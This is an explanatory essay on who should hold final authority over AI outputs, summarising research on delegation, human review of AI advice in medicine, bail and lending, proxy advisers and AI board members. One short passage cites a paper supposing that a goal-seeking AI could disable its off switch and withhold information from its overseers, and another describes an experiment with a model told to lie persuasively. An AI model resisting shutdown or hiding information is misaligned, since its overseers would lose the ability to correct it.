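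Suppose the best advertising budget for the kettle could be anything from nothing to £1 million, and the managing director considers every figure equally likely. The product manager knows the best figure but always wants £100,000 more. If the director lets him decide, the budget will be £100,000 too high. If she asks him for the best figure and sets the budget herself, he will inflate it, she will expect this and discount it, and he will inflate it further.

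In the standard model of such conversations, he can credibly tell her only whether the right figure is above or below £300,000. She then spends £150,000 if he says "below" and £650,000 if he says "above". If the right figure is exactly £300,000, he wants £400,000, which is halfway between her two responses, so he has no reason to lie about which side the figure is on. Her budget is wrong by about £145,000 on average. She does better by letting him decide, even though she knows he will overspend.

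If the adviser wants a budget £300,000 too high, nothing he says is credible and his boss should set the budget herself. Choosing £500,000 makes her wrong by £250,000 on average, compared with £300,000 if he decides. This fits Dessein's general result that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with what the boss doesn't know. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. An adviser who fears a veto has a reason to propose what she will accept instead of what he thinks is right.

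This result will surprise anyone who thinks a veto has no drawbacks, but it depends on the boss knowing how biased her adviser is. The managing director can calculate what she would lose by delegating only because she knows that he wants £100,000 too much. A firm that buys an AI system may have no estimate of the system's bias, in which case a veto also protects the firm if the bias is larger than it expected.

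Economists have found conditions that favour advice. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, an informed division that advises honestly gets the same outcome as it would if it made the decision itself. Their later paper, *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, considers an expert who chooses what to study. He learns only what he needs for his own preferred action if he can make the decision himself. If he has to persuade someone else, he may do better to gather information useful to both of them, because the decision-maker will discount anything one-sided.

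Bosses may also keep decisions because they enjoy making them. Dessein and Holden (2021) analyse a hierarchy of people who like power and find that uninformed superiors may fail to delegate, and that this hoarding is worst at the top. If they are right, a chief executive may insist on a final say over an AI system's output because they like power, rather than because they doubt the system's accuracy.

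### Withholding authority from a more accurate AI

The argument that delegation encourages initiative applies to an employee who works alongside an ordinary prediction program, but not directly to the program itself, which doesn't work harder when its owner promises not to overrule it. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans developed this point in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, a firm can give the decision to an AI system whose choices are closer to the firm's interests, or to an employee who must make an effort to learn about the options.

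Suppose the software picks the best kettle 80 per cent of the time and the product manager alone picks it 75 per cent of the time. If he studies the market and also sees the software's choice, he picks it 85 per cent of the time. But if the software has the final say, he stops studying the market, and the company gets the best kettle only 80 per cent of the time. The company does better by letting him decide, although the software is more accurate than he is alone. Athey, Bryan and Gans show that a firm in this position may even prefer to invest less in making its AI reliable, so that the employee doesn't rely on it.

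Letting a person keep the right to decide won't help if he stops working out his own answers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows why someone might accept an AI recommendation even when he would be more accurate alone. Suppose a correct answer is worth £10 to him, and working it out himself raises his chance of being correct from 90 to 92 per cent. He gains 20 pence on average, so he will accept the recommendation if he would rather give up 20 pence than do the work. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions, which would get him to do the work, but a badly designed bonus would also reward him for working alone when the software is better.

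Paying a finance clerk only for correct results becomes very expensive as the software he checks improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) generalises a finding by Bastani and Cachon (2025) about employees who can either check an AI system's answer or submit it unchecked. Suppose checking an invoice takes effort that the clerk values at £2, and a check catches 80 per cent of the software's mistakes.

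| The software's error rate | Extra chance of a correct result if she checks | Bonus per correct result needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | £25 |
| 1% | 0.8% | £250 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | £2,500 |

If a firm paid an employee a bonus for each invoice that came out right, it would pay on nearly every invoice, since nearly all of them come out right whether she checks or not. The bonus needed to make her check grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Planting a few faulty invoices and rewarding her for catching them could be cheaper.

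The assumption that software has no incentives may fail for more capable systems. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests using Aghion and Tirole's model to treat the human and the machine as strategic actors. A system that pursues a goal could have reason to disable its off switch, and to withhold the information people need to use the switch well. If it withheld that information, people would keep formal authority while *E* fell towards zero.

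Most of this work is theoretical. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on technology and the design of work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds authority over decisions. The count comes from a single-author working paper and depends on the search terms used, but it suggests that companies have few tested results to guide them.

### Experts who lost the right to overrule

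Some companies already let software make decisions and leave their experts to explain them. In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied three such groups through observation, documents and interviews.

| Experts | Employer | What the AI decides | Who hears about it from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | A large German bank | Whether to approve a loan | The customer |
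| Seed sorters | A plant-breeding company | Which seeds to select | Supply chain managers |
| Recruiters | A consumer goods firm | Which candidates to select | Senior managers |

None of these experts could easily overrule the software. The loan consultant received a page of rules that approximated the reasons for a refusal. Mayer and colleagues found that experts who learned what their clients needed, and adapted their explanations, could rebuild some of their authority and get clients to accept the decisions. Experts who didn't adapt left clients with results they could neither understand nor support.

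This is authority in the sense of being believed, and a consultant can have it without any control over the loan. It also creates a risk for customers, because a consultant with good social skills can make a mistaken refusal easier to accept, and a customer who accepts it is less likely to complain to someone who could reverse it.

Experts who keep a role in the decision can lose influence through the way they present an AI system's output. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a comparison of two regional planning organisations in the western United States, based on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Both used UrbanSim, which simulates how a region might look 20 years after a policy change. At one, called Ocean, planners showed the public detailed 3D scenes and spoke of what "will happen". Audiences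 treated the scenes as the actual future and lost interest in the planners. At the other, called Mountain, planners used ordinary charts, limited the detail and treated the simulation as one tool among several, and people continued to rely on the planners.

Mountain and Ocean may differ in ways other than their graphics, and planners can stay influential without making better plans. Mountain also limited the public's part in the modelling, which residents might reasonably resent. Still, Ocean's planners made a mistake that other experts could easily repeat. They presented an uncertain forecast as fact, which leads an audience to think it no longer needs an adviser.

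### Directors who rely on experts

A company's directors are in much the same position as the busy managing director. They meet a few times a year and decide on matters that officers, accountants and bankers know far better. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors from liability for relying on advice but doesn't give the adviser any right to decide. The protection covers good-faith reliance on the company's records and on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on outside advisers if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the adviser's professional or expert competence, and if the company selected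 the adviser with reasonable care.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows where the protection ends. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the transport company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. He presented the deal to the board in about 20 minutes. The directors had no written valuation and hadn't read the merger agreement. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, but his figures came from a study of whether a buyer could finance a purchase, not from an attempt to value the company. The board approved the sale after about two hours.

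The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. The directors argued that they had relied on their officers' reports. The court replied that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". It found that Van Gorkom and the financial officer had given the board no informed opinion on the company's value, which the directors would have discovered by asking a few questions. The court did not require directors to hire an outside valuer, and it did not find that these directors had acted in bad faith.

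The dissenters had a reasonable point, because the directors were experienced business people who knew the company, and the offer was well above the market price. Many people in business thought the judgment harsh. In 1986 Delaware let companies adopt charter provisions that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The directors in Van Gorkom would probably face much less financial risk today. The case still describes what a board has to do to be protected by section 141(e).

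The section refers to outside advice from "any other person", which fits AI awkwardly because a program isn't a person. A board that relies on software to value a company would be safer if a competent officer or banker presented the result, adopted it as his own opinion and knew enough to answer questions about it. If he only read the figure aloud, the directors would be in nearly the same position as Trans Union's board, which relied on a number without asking where it came from.

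### Proxy advisers

Shareholders vote on who sits on a company's board, and usually on executives' pay and mergers. A large fund manager may have 30,000 votes to cast in a year. At half an hour each, they would take 15,000 hours, or a year's work for more than eight people. Many investors therefore buy research and voting recommendations from a proxy adviser, usually Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis.

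Proxy advisers' work gives them no votes and no power to order a company to do anything. The right to vote belongs to the shareholder, or to a fund manager who votes on the shareholder's behalf. In the United States, a registered fund manager must vote in its clients' best interest even if it hires an adviser. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that selling voting advice doesn't count as soliciting votes under the securities laws, so advisers fall outside the rules that govern people who campaign for shareholders' votes.

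Proxy advisers such as ISS have more power in practice than their formal role suggests. Some investors let the adviser's system fill in their ballots and submit them unless someone intervenes, which makes the recommendation a decision by default. The rate at which funds' votes match ISS's recommendations, which critics often cite, overstates ISS's influence, partly because some investors pay it to apply voting policies they wrote themselves.

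*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), by Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen, measures how the proxy adviser ISS affects shareholder votes on executive pay. ISS looked more closely at pay when a company's share returns fell below a cut-off. Companies just below the cut-off were much like those just above it, but were more likely to get a negative recommendation. By comparing the two groups, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support in votes on pay by about 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011. That is a large effect for an adviser with no vote, though the estimate applies only to companies near the cut-off in those two years.

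Investors have begun to replace proxy advisers' recommendations with their own tools. In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using proxy advisers for its US votes and instead use Proxy IQ, an in-house AI platform that analyses company data and gives recommendations to its portfolio managers. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, said in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single standard set of voting recommendations in 2027 and instead help clients apply their own views. Politics may also have encouraged investors to leave, since the US president ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to examine the advisers' influence.

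A fund manager that produces its own voting recommendations still casts the vote and owes its clients the same legal duty, but it now chooses the criteria itself. JPMorgan's staff can set them to suit its clients, and one adviser's mistake will no longer affect as many shareholders at once. But companies and journalists can read and criticise ISS's published policies, while a private tool's criteria may be harder to see. A portfolio manager with hundreds of votes to cast also has as little time to question Proxy IQ's recommendations as she had to question ISS's.

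### AI systems on company boards

Several companies have announced that an AI system has joined their board. The roles differ, and none clearly makes the system legally a director.

| System | Organisation | Announced role |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL (2014) | Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong | Board member, in practice treated as an observer |
| Aiden Insight (2024) | International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi | Observer without a vote |
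| SKAI (2025) | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | Board member with a vote |

Delaware requires every director to be a human being, as does Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies. Some other places, including Hong Kong, let one company serve as a director of another in certain cases, but a program isn't a company either. Unless special legislation for the fund provides otherwise, SKAI's vote has doubtful legal force. This would matter most in a close vote. If the human directors split four to four on an investment, an opponent could argue that SKAI's vote in favour didn't count and the motion had failed.

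An observer has no vote but can still have authority. Deep Knowledge Ventures' partners said they had agreed not to make an investment unless the program VITAL supported it. That agreement gave VITAL a veto in practice, although the partners could abandon it at their next meeting. If a Delaware board tried to make such a promise irrevocable, the promise would probably conflict with the board's duty to manage the company itself.

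Directors can legally reach the same result without announcing it, by voting as the software recommends. Their resolution would be valid because humans passed it, and a shareholder challenging it would have to show, as in *Van Gorkom*, that the directors hadn't informed themselves. Shareholders can't sue or remove the software, and it has no money to pay damages, so the human directors would be accountable for the vote.

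## What a human final say over AI output achieves

Many organisations that use AI have a person who can refuse its recommendations, such as the arbitrator who reviews a drafted award or the clinician who signs an insurer's denial. Most assume that this person will improve the results by refusing bad advice. Researchers test this by giving the same task to people alone, to the AI alone, and to people who see the AI's answer before they decide. If the people who see the AI's answer score lower than the AI alone, their refusals do more harm than good, at least to accuracy.

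### Experiments with older systems

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations studied, a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

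The average combines opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI when the AI was better.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

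On hotel reviews, people's accuracy rose 14 percentage points with the software's help and would have risen another four if they had copied all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the software at a task are also better at noticing when it is wrong. If this hypothesis is right, the people given the final say will often be less able to notice the software's errors, because organisations often buy a system when it is more accurate than their staff.

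Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, with systems much weaker than today's, and gave people little chance to learn when to trust the software. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found only ten in which any participants were told the correct answers as they went along. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse with the AI than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they got both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range includes zero. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

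### Experiments with language models

Later experiments use large language models, which can generate arguments and citations to support their answers. These models are newer than those in the 2024 review, but AI companies have since released stronger ones.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and sources given by a system built on the model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The system's accuracy on the same 736 decisions, calculated from the published counts, was 87.5 per cent. In 219 cases, the physician's initial answer differed from the system's and one of the two was right.

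| First answers | Physician ended up right | Physician ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right (171) | 110 | 61 |
| Physician right, AI wrong (48) | 31 | 17 |

The physicians avoided 31 of the system's mistakes by keeping their own answers, but they also kept 61 mistakes of their own. They resisted wrong advice about two times in three, so they were not deferring blindly, but the AI was right so much more often that keeping their own answers still led to more mistakes than it avoided.

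The AI's sources helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI was wrong and physicians thought none of its sources supported it, they kept 23 of 25 correct answers. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, but the drop is large. It is a problem for rules that treat showing the basis of a recommendation as a safeguard, such as the FDA's exemption for decision-support software.

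Trials with doctors and other language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises three of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

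People can learn to distrust an unreliable adviser if they find out when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants discussed five science, logic and probability questions with an adviser. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the advice of an AI with a perfect record 67 per cent of the time, and of one that had always been wrong 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the accurate AI's advice 38 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one's 48 per cent, so a perfect record did not increase acceptance.

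Feedback only partly solved the problem. In the first experiment, with 123 students and GPT-4.5, 61 per cent still accepted the assistant's answer to a fifth question after it had been wrong about the previous four. They had felt unsure about that question, and people are most likely to ask for advice when they are unsure. Jones and colleagues had told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and to lie if necessary, so their results apply more to a misleading assistant than to one that makes ordinary mistakes.

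### Cognitive surrender

In the experiments above, people had to look at the AI's answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose whether to consult a chatbot. They coined the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting its answer with little or no scrutiny. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older model. The model's competence hardly mattered, because hidden instructions determined whether each answer was right or wrong.

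The first study gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by about 12 percentage points, although half its answers were wrong.

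The 80 per cent figure is the rate at which people followed the chatbot. It overstates the chatbot's influence because the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, which many people would have given anyway. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, and it includes people who never opened the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave then tried to change how carefully people checked. In a study of 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the group without money or feedback rejected 20 per cent. Surrender therefore depends partly on incentives, but even the paid group accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A 30-second limit had the opposite effect. When the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it rejected its answer and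 found the correct one about 20 per cent of the time across all the studies, but only 6 per cent of the time under the limit.

### When advice scores below the adviser

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that explains why a person with good advice can do worse than the adviser. It has four ingredients:

- p_H is the person's accuracy alone;
- p_AI is the AI's accuracy alone;
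- HR, the hit rate, is how often the person accepts right advice after first disagreeing with it;
- FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often the person accepts wrong advice after first disagreeing with it.

The formula assumes that people don't change an answer the AI agrees with, and that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. A person with advice can then end up right in three ways. Both were right from the start, or the person was right and refused wrong advice, or the person was wrong and accepted right advice:

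accuracy with advice = p_H p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_AI HR

Suppose a loan officer judges 70 per cent of applications correctly, the software judges 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she accepts the software's advice 60 per cent of the time if it is right and 40 per cent if it is wrong. Both are right on 56 per cent of applications, she correctly rejects the software's advice on another 8.4 per cent, and she correctly accepts it over her own judgement on another 14.4 per cent. Her final accuracy is therefore 78.8 per cent, which is below the software's 80.

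Alternatively, she and the software could judge each application separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second officer, who is also right 70 per cent of the time, breaks the tie without advice. The two procedures give these results for 1,000 applications.

| First answers | Applications | Right if she takes advice | Right if a colleague breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
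| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| She is right, the software wrong | 140 | 84 | 98 |
| She is wrong, the software right | 240 | 144 | 168 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 788 | 826 |

With advice, when the officer rejects the software's answer, she prevents 84 of its mistakes but keeps 96 of her own. Tie-breaking works better because the two officers have to judge only the application, not the software. Its 82.6 per cent holds only if the officers and the software make their mistakes independently. If the same misleading payslip leads all three to the same mistake, a second opinion doesn't correct it.

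*Beyond AI advice* tests the two procedures on ten existing datasets, mostly from older systems, with more than 41,000 human judgements about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk of rearrest. The tie-breaking results come from combining answers that people had already given separately, not from a trial of the procedure. Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall, but it required considerable extra work because 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed a second person.

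This was mostly because people refused good advice. When they first disagreed with the AI, they accepted its advice only 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disputes in which it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of those in which it was wrong. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too, so the independence assumption failed where it was most needed.

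With these rates, accuracy in the loan example falls to about 75.4 per cent with advice and about 79.6 per cent with tie-breaking. The gap between the two procedures is close to the one in the data, but neither now beats the software's 80 per cent.

The loan officer's refusals do more harm on balance when the software is more accurate. If its accuracy rises to 95 per cent and she keeps her original habits, she will be right 85.7 per cent of the time with advice. That is more than before, but in every 1,000 cases her refusals now prevent 21 of the software's mistakes and leave 114 of her own uncorrected. Tie-breaking would reach only 88.9 per cent. With software this accurate, a final say can improve accuracy only if she rarely refuses the advice and has good reasons when she does.

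### Judges who use bail scores

Judges deciding on bail have more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments, and they more often know something about a case that the AI doesn't. Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The studies below cover older tools, some of which simply add up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions.

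Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of a tool that recommended either requiring cash bail or releasing the defendant on a signature. The trial covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court departed from the tool's recommendation in roughly 30 per cent of cases when it did not see the recommendation, and roughly 25 per cent when it did. Seeing the recommendation therefore produced a net increase in agreement of only about 5 percentage points, to about 75 per cent. It did not detectably make the court's decisions more accurate, but following the tool automatically would have made them worse, so the human final say was valuable with a tool this weak.

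In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants. Because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, they compared judges who received similar cases but released different numbers of defendants. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, and seem to have relied more on relevant facts the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic recent events.

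The two findings are compatible, since they concern different courts and tools. The second is a strong argument against giving every judge the same freedom to override, but a court would need years of data to identify the judges in the 10 per cent.

### Radiologists who use AI

Wrong advice can make radiologists much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI and was deliberately wrong for 12 of them. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

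Results from ordinary clinics are better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed more than 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and they didn't call more women back for tests. The radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

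The German system labelled some images normal from the start, but it raised alerts about suspicious images only after a radiologist had judged them clear. Radiologists changed their minds after about 1,080 of some 3,960 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also sent about 8,000 images for discussion with colleagues even though the software had labelled them normal. As a result, about 1,900 women returned for tests, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

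Those 20 women benefited from the radiologists' power to disagree, but many others had an anxious wait as a result. It is harder to know how many of the 2,880 or so alerts that radiologists dismissed pointed to real cancers, because most of those women had no further tests at the time.

### How a recommendation moves the blame

A judge risks bad publicity if a released defendant commits a new crime, but an unnecessary night in jail doesn't make the news. Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) compares similar bail cases in Kentucky in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions about 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks this happened because judges could point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffended.

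If following advice protects an expert from blame, rejecting it can expose her to blame. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had also missed it, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. The difference is partly reasonable, because a warning is a reason to look again. But a radiologist who expects to be judged this way may accept alerts she believes are false, and her patients will then have tests they don't need.

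The person with the final say may also take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly, in confusing conditions, after years of automation doing most of the flying.

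The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Amazon has asked senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This is ordinary supervision if a senior engineer can read the changes properly, but if AI triples the number of changes and she has no extra time to review them, her signature mainly lets the company assign blame.

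### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes a more general criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
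3. Requiring oversight therefore doesn't fix a faulty algorithm, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to use.
4. Governments then adopt systems they should have rejected, and when something goes wrong, front-line staff answer for it.

Step 3 takes the argument beyond careless reviewers. Green argues that a useless check can be worse than no check, because without it officials would have had to defend the algorithm on its merits. The British government's response to bias in police face recognition looks like an example. The government defended its continued use of the system partly by saying that someone visually assesses every match, but gave no evidence of how many wrong matches the assessors catch.

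Green would rightly make agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. But his second step is too sweeping if it means that people add nothing. In Dane County the court did better than the tool would have, and German radiologists found cancers that the software had labelled normal. Each system has to be tested with the people who will oversee it to see whether they can, as Green's proposal would require.

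### What accuracy scores leave out

Defenders of a human final say can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy, such as catching unusual cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula may predict very reliably that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

Experiments are bad at measuring the benefit of catching rare errors. If a pharmacist stops one lethal prescription in 10,000, accuracy rises by a hundredth of a percentage point, and a study with a few hundred cases will probably contain no such prescription. But people often see exceptions where there are none. Most of the judges who overrode the bail algorithm presumably thought they had spotted something special about the defendant, and most were wrong.

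A second purpose is to let people contest decisions. Someone who has been refused a loan or lost a benefit may want to point out a fact the system never considered, and needs a person who can listen and change the outcome. Accuracy scores don't measure whether the applicant could answer the case against her. The need to hear such challenges is a good reason to have a human available, but it doesn't require one to approve every case in advance. An officer who approved the refusal may even be the wrong person to hear the complaint.

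The third purpose is accountability. A named person has to give reasons and can lose her job or licence for bad ones, whereas software can't. Accountability also has value that accuracy doesn't measure, provided she controlled the outcome. If she didn't, making her answer for it turns her into the crumple zone Elish describes.

### Conditions for a real final say

A final say serves any of these purposes only if the person who holds it can use it. That person needs time, independent information, competence, the power to refuse, and freedom from punishment for refusing.

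Time is the easiest to check, because a manager needs only arithmetic. The finance clerk with 400 payments to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If comparing an invoice with the order and the delivery note takes five minutes, she can check 96. The firm can hire more clerks, send her only the largest or most unusual payments, or admit that the agent decides the ones she can't check. It shouldn't describe all 400 as human-approved. The same applies to an insurer whose doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a claim.

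She also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If she sees only its summary of the invoice, she can notice a contradiction within the summary but not an invented supplier. Sources the system picked to support its own answer are not independent either, as the dermatologists' experience suggests. Where a case justifies the effort, she should record her own decision before seeing the agent's.

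Competence here means being able to tell good advice from bad, and years of experience don't guarantee it. A firm can test a clerk for it by planting faulty invoices, as long as it also counts the correct payments the clerk refuses. Reviewers can lose the skill as they use the system. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. Airlines face the same problem and encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, according to The Straits Times. Telling reviewers how earlier cases turned out should also help, although some outcomes can't be known, such as whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid a loan.

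A reviewer with the power to refuse must also have a workable alternative, such as paying the supplier by hand or sending the patient to a doctor, and her refusal must take effect before the system acts. Lerch's chief had no alternative when his staff brought him a single letter to sign. The EU's AI Act covers part of this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, it sets no minimum time per case and does not expressly protect someone who refuses.

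That protection may matter most. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100, for reasons that included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. An employer can create the same fear without threatening anyone. If the clerk's firm ranks its staff by payments cleared per hour, every refusal lowers her ranking, while a false invoice she approves may go unnoticed until the annual audit.

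## Where authority over AI outputs should sit

The finance clerk can properly check only 96 of the 400 payments that reach her each day. Instead of telling her to hurry, her firm could change who does what. She and the agent could judge the larger invoices separately and compare answers. The agent could pay the rest, with the firm hearing complaints afterwards, or managers could write payment rules for software to apply. The right choice depends mostly on the kind of decision, and less than people might expect on how good the software is.

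### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who sets the aims | Who can stop an action | Who should answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and a person decides | The person, within her employer's policy | The person, before it happens | The person if she had the means to refuse, otherwise her employer |
| A person and AI judge separately and a rule combines their answers | Whoever writes the rule | Whoever runs the process, but neither judge alone | Whoever wrote the rule |
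| AI decides within set limits and people hear appeals | Whoever sets the limits, though the system fills in the details | The limits block some actions beforehand, and an appeal officer can reverse others afterwards | The organisation that set the limits, and the supplier if the system was faulty |
| People set the policy and AI applies it | The policymakers | The policymakers, by suspending the policy | The policymakers for a bad policy, and the operator for a misapplied one |

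The first arrangement lets a person use facts the system lacks, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. The experiments on human review suggest that it works badly when the system is more accurate than the person or when the person has no time to review its output.

Separate judgements avoid part of this problem. If the answers are yes or no, a second person can break ties, as in the loan example. If they are amounts, the organisation can average them. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives a formula for this:

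action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a source the organisation has already validated, not necessarily a person. The weight given to the AI's recommendation is α, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI recommends that a fund put 60 per cent of its money in shares, and the fund's usual process recommends 40 per cent. If α is 0.25, the fund puts 45 per cent in shares.

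Dixon proposes adjusting α as evidence about the AI's reliability comes in, and giving that evidence more weight than the AI's stated confidence. In simulations, this adaptive method did better than five simpler ones when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the reference process did better. The tests used artificial data and past market prices, so they are weak evidence about hospitals or welfare offices. Averaging is also impossible for many decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient. Whoever chooses α has a great deal of authority over cases they may never see.

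Letting AI decide within limits is quick and frees people to spend their time on disputed cases. But it depends on the people harmed noticing and complaining, and it can be unclear who is accountable for the harm. Chief Talent Officer describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US federal judge let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against a supplier of screening software, on the theory that employers may have delegated rejecting candidates to the supplier. No court has yet ruled on whether the supplier is liable.

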